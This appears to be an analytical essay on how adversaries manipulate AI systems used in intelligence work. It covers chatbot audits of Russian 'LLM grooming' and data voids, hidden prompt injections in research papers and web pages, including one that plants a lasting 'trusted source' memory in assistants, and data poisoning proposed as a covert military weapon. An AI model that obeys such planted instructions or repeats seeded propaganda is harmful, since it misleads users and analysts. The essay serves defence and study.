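For the NewsGuard audit, researchers put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots. They asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither.

The 34% is a poor estimate of what an honest user would see. A third of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist, and some of those included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. The audit also doesn't show that the network caused all the false answers. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to its articles, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore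 had no such link, although two of the chatbots never cite sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network. Only four answers, or 1%, used the network's pages to support a false claim.

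They attribute these cases to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly poor ones. The citations are consistent with this explanation. None of the 96 answers to the three prompts about well-known false claims that major media had debunked cited the network. All 34 citations were in answers to the ten narrower prompts, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia that closely followed the network's own stories.

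Alyukov and colleagues present this as evidence against successful grooming, but the two explanations are compatible, as an article on the website Riddle also argues. An opponent can look for a data void and fill it, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create one artificially. Their study is better evidence that the network had not changed chatbots' answers on widely covered subjects. It cannot distinguish the effects of training from those of search because, as an appendix explains, it did not control whether the chatbots searched the web. The repeated answers also cover only 13 prompts.

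They conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to see such material, since it takes a very specific question on a poorly covered topic. But intelligence analysts routinely ask that kind of question. For example, a question about whether a minor foreign port is loading naval stores this week may fall into a data void that the opposing navy could fill with its own material.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test by NPR and NewsGuard, which used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The test covered six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots refuted the falsehood about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than ordinary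 search results did. Search results counted as failures when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them.

| Test | Size | Result on false claims | Citations of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 claims, 450 answers | 34% repeated | 12% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | 5% supported | 8% of answers |
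| NDR, 2026, reported by Centrum.cz | 30 queries | – | 2 of 30 queries |
| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions | about 75% refuted | no separate figure |

These figures do not establish a trend. The tests used different claims, which alone can change the result a great deal. NewsGuard's July 2024 audit of stories linked to Dougan found a share of 32%, while its overall share for 2024 was 18%, according to Odessa Journal. Companies may also fix the particular answers that fail. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them. Repeating those queries would therefore show an improvement that might not extend to new falsehoods.

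The NPR test was also entirely in English. NPR cites a *Nature* study in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese. The study found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. An analyst who searches in the opponent's language to get closer to events may therefore get answers more influenced by the opponent.

### Which defence would have stopped which answer

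NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, and six repeated the claim as fact. One cited three articles from a single site in the Portal Kombat network. Blocking the network's sites would have removed all three. Checking the claim against other sources would also have exposed it, because the company behind Truth Social said the app had never been available in Ukraine.

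Four chatbots repeated as fact a claim that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. The claim came from a video staged by Storm-1516, another Russian influence operation, and publicised by Portal Kombat. Filtering out Portal Kombat's articles would have left the video on social media. Counting the pages that reported the event would have made the claim look better supported than it was, since they all depended on the same video. An analyst would have needed to find out who first posted it and whether anyone independent had seen the event.

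In Estonia, a journalist from the newspaper *Postimees* asked ChatGPT why Aivo Peterson, whom Centrum.cz describes as a Russian agent, faced a treason charge. ChatGPT repeatedly referred to TASS, the Russian state news agency from which Portal Kombat takes much of its material. Blocking Portal Kombat's copies would have made no difference to this answer. The citation was the useful defence here, because an analyst who sees "TASS" knows whose account it is. An agency would not want to block TASS, since it needs to know what Moscow is saying, but it could label such material and not count it as independent support.

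Filters also need continual updating because the network keeps adding domains. Provenance tracking stays useful for longer than filtering if it records common ownership or copying. An agency that traced all 150 sites to TigerWeb could count them as one source, and a tool that matched each article to its original could do the same for new sites. NDR found that Telegram channels supplied 80% of the German edition's sources, so it should be possible to trace many of the originals.

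Asking a second chatbot is weak corroboration, although Vinci, a former CIA officer, recommends it in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, along with comparing several newspapers. On the Truth Social question, a user who got the false answer and picked another of the ten chatbots at random would have had a five in nine chance of getting it again. Vinci also suggests testing a chatbot on questions whose answers the user already knows, for example by looking at recent satellite images before asking about troops. This check uses evidence independent of the chatbot's sources, but if an opponent has planted material on only one subject, tests on other subjects will not reveal it.

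In a true data void, there may be nothing to compare the claim against. The agency should then report that the claim is unconfirmed and collect new information. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) argues that US forces should feed their AI systems structured reports from people who have seen local conditions firsthand. A person at the port could settle the question quickly, though human sources can also fabricate reports.

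### Hidden instructions in papers and web pages

People have also planted instructions for AI systems in public documents, mostly for private advantage. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 research papers posted online, with lead authors from 14 institutions, contained instructions for AI reviewers to give positive reviews, hidden in white or tiny type. One author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The finding shows that people attempted this manipulation, but not that any paper gained a better review.

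In February 2026, Microsoft reported a commercial form of manipulation that more closely resembles an intelligence problem. Over 60 days, it found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies behind web buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The prompts also told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, its later answers on other subjects could be slanted without any action that would stand out in a security log. An agency could prevent this by stopping its models from saving anything from outside material as a lasting preference.

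Google researchers searched a large archive of public web pages for prompt injections and reported in April 2026 that many were pranks, attempts to improve search rankings or efforts to keep AI crawlers away. The malicious ones were mostly unsophisticated, but their number grew by about a third between November 2025 and February 2026. Such a search finds wording that researchers already recognise, so it is more likely to miss a carefully written instruction than a crude one.

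The security company Palo Alto Networks described a more clearly harmful attempt in March 2026. A page selling goods through deceptive advertising contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The attempt resembles an attack on an agency's sorting model because both are meant to get past an automatic check before a person looks.

Some widely reported cases were only tests. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that became public in June 2025, would have let a hostile email extract a company's data. Researchers found it, Microsoft repaired it, and the company said no customers had been harmed. EchoLeak shows that a real product was vulnerable, but counting it as an attack would exaggerate the amount of harmful use. None of these examples involved a state trying to mislead an intelligence analyst. A simple filter, or software that removes invisible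 text, also has a good chance of catching the cruder ones.

### Tyres on bombers and ships painted on quays

Physical deception in the war in Ukraine is much better documented than its effect on AI. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers. Early explanations included protection against drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation, that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

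Her statement shows that a senior American official considered the method effective against image recognition. She did not publish test results or identify a weapon that had missed because of the tyres, and Russia has not explained why it uses them. When Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, footage showed tyres on some of the bombers they struck. Human operators were guiding drones by video, so those strikes are weak evidence of how well the tyres work against a detector.

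Other deceptions were meant to fool people. The UK Ministry of Defence said in 2024 that Russia had painted silhouettes of ships on quays, probably to confuse drone operators. Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and a Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* in 2022 that these decoys had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. If that claim is right, the decoys worked whether or not any AI was involved.

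Using tyres or plywood requires no knowledge of the detector, unlike using the printed patches that failed in RAND's desert test. An agency could retrain its detector on images of aircraft covered in tyres, but only after an analyst had noticed the tyres. Radar could help distinguish a painted silhouette from a ship, and repeated images would show that the silhouette never moved. Neither check would necessarily expose a full-size decoy with a radar signature similar to a real ship's.

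### A false report without an attacker

Bad information can do serious damage even when nobody has tampered with it. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to CNN, which cited four anonymous sources.

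Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst with US special operations forces in the Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when a closer check of the report stopped the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The Pentagon had issued no official statement, so the details depend on CNN's sources.

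The second use of AI probably made the error harder to see, because it formatted a chatbot's guess as a finished report. The check caught the error, but it should have come before the report circulated. When a claim could start a military operation, an agency could require someone other than the author to check the key fact against the original intelligence.

A reviewer following that rule would notice if the model had misread a genuine manifest, but not if an opponent had forged the manifest, because the forgery would match the model's report. To detect the forgery, the reviewer would need separate evidence about the cargo, such as images of the loading or records from another port.

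### Corrupting data as a military strategy

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that military AI systems will make data a military target. American forces use one such system, the Maven Smart System, for purposes including targeting in the conflict with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable tools. The more a military depends on these systems, the more an opponent gains by corrupting the data they learn from and analyse.

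On Bresnick and Probasco's argument, defence is difficult because these systems generally become more useful as they take in more data, which encourages militaries to add commercial and open-source material to their own sensor data and secret reporting. Each added source gives an opponent another place to plant false information, and AI makes it easier to produce false images and documents in bulk. They add that an attack may also cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation that the attacker did not intend.

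The extract in Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the Chinese ship as its example of the danger. The incident shows that an AI system working from mixed sources can bring armed forces close to a confrontation. None of the accounts suggests that an opponent planted the error, so the incident is not evidence that anyone has adopted data corruption as a strategy. The case that opponents have the motive and opportunity to corrupt data is strong, but the public evidence that they have done so is much weaker.

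In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of rival militaries. He thinks an engineer working inside the rival's programme would have the best chance of success. He would also count it as a gain if the rival lost confidence in its AI and went back to slower human decisions. Conti says that using people to deliver poisoned data is "not hypothetical", but as evidence he cites the number of Chinese doctoral students who stay in the United States, not a known operation.

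### Why public incidents are a poor measure of frequency

An attempt enters the public record only if someone notices it, recognises it as deliberate and discloses it. With $N$ attempts,

$$\text{expected public incidents}=N\times P(\text{noticed})\times P(\text{recognised}\mid\text{noticed})\times P(\text{disclosed}\mid\text{recognised})$$

Suppose opponents of an agency make 200 attempts to manipulate its AI. If the agency notices 10% of them, recognises half of those as deliberate and discloses a tenth of the ones it recognises, the public hears of one. If the agency noticed 20% instead, the public would hear of two, although the number of attempts had not changed.

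All three probabilities are likely to be low for intelligence work. The most successful manipulation produces a believable assessment that nobody questions. If someone does discover an error, it may look like an ordinary mistake by the model, and investigators who find planted data may be unable to tell who put it there. Conti considers poisoning by a human agent "nearly impossible to attribute". Agencies also have reason not to disclose attacks, because doing so would show the opponent what they had detected and which tools they use.

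The chance of public exposure also differs greatly between methods. Portal Kombat is well known partly because it has to publish openly to work, whereas a compromised engineer leaves nothing for journalists to count. The public record may therefore overstate how common flooding is relative to hidden backdoors.

Exaggeration distorts the record in the other direction. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence, which helps justify their budgets, so Dougan's boast is poor evidence of success. Companies that sell monitoring also benefit when the threat looks large. In SC Media's *'The Flip'*, Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force intelligence leader, cites 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content from the first week of the recent escalation with Iran. The count comes from Cyabra, a firm she advises. It may be accurate, but it measures what people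 published and viewed and doesn't show whether any of that content changed an AI system's output.

An agency could get a better estimate by examining a random sample of the material its tools use, including items that had not been flagged as suspicious. If reviewers checked 300 documents and found none that an opponent had planted, the true share could still be as high as about 1%. In a collection of ten million documents, that would be up to 100,000 planted ones, and the number could be higher if the reviewers had missed planted documents in the sample.
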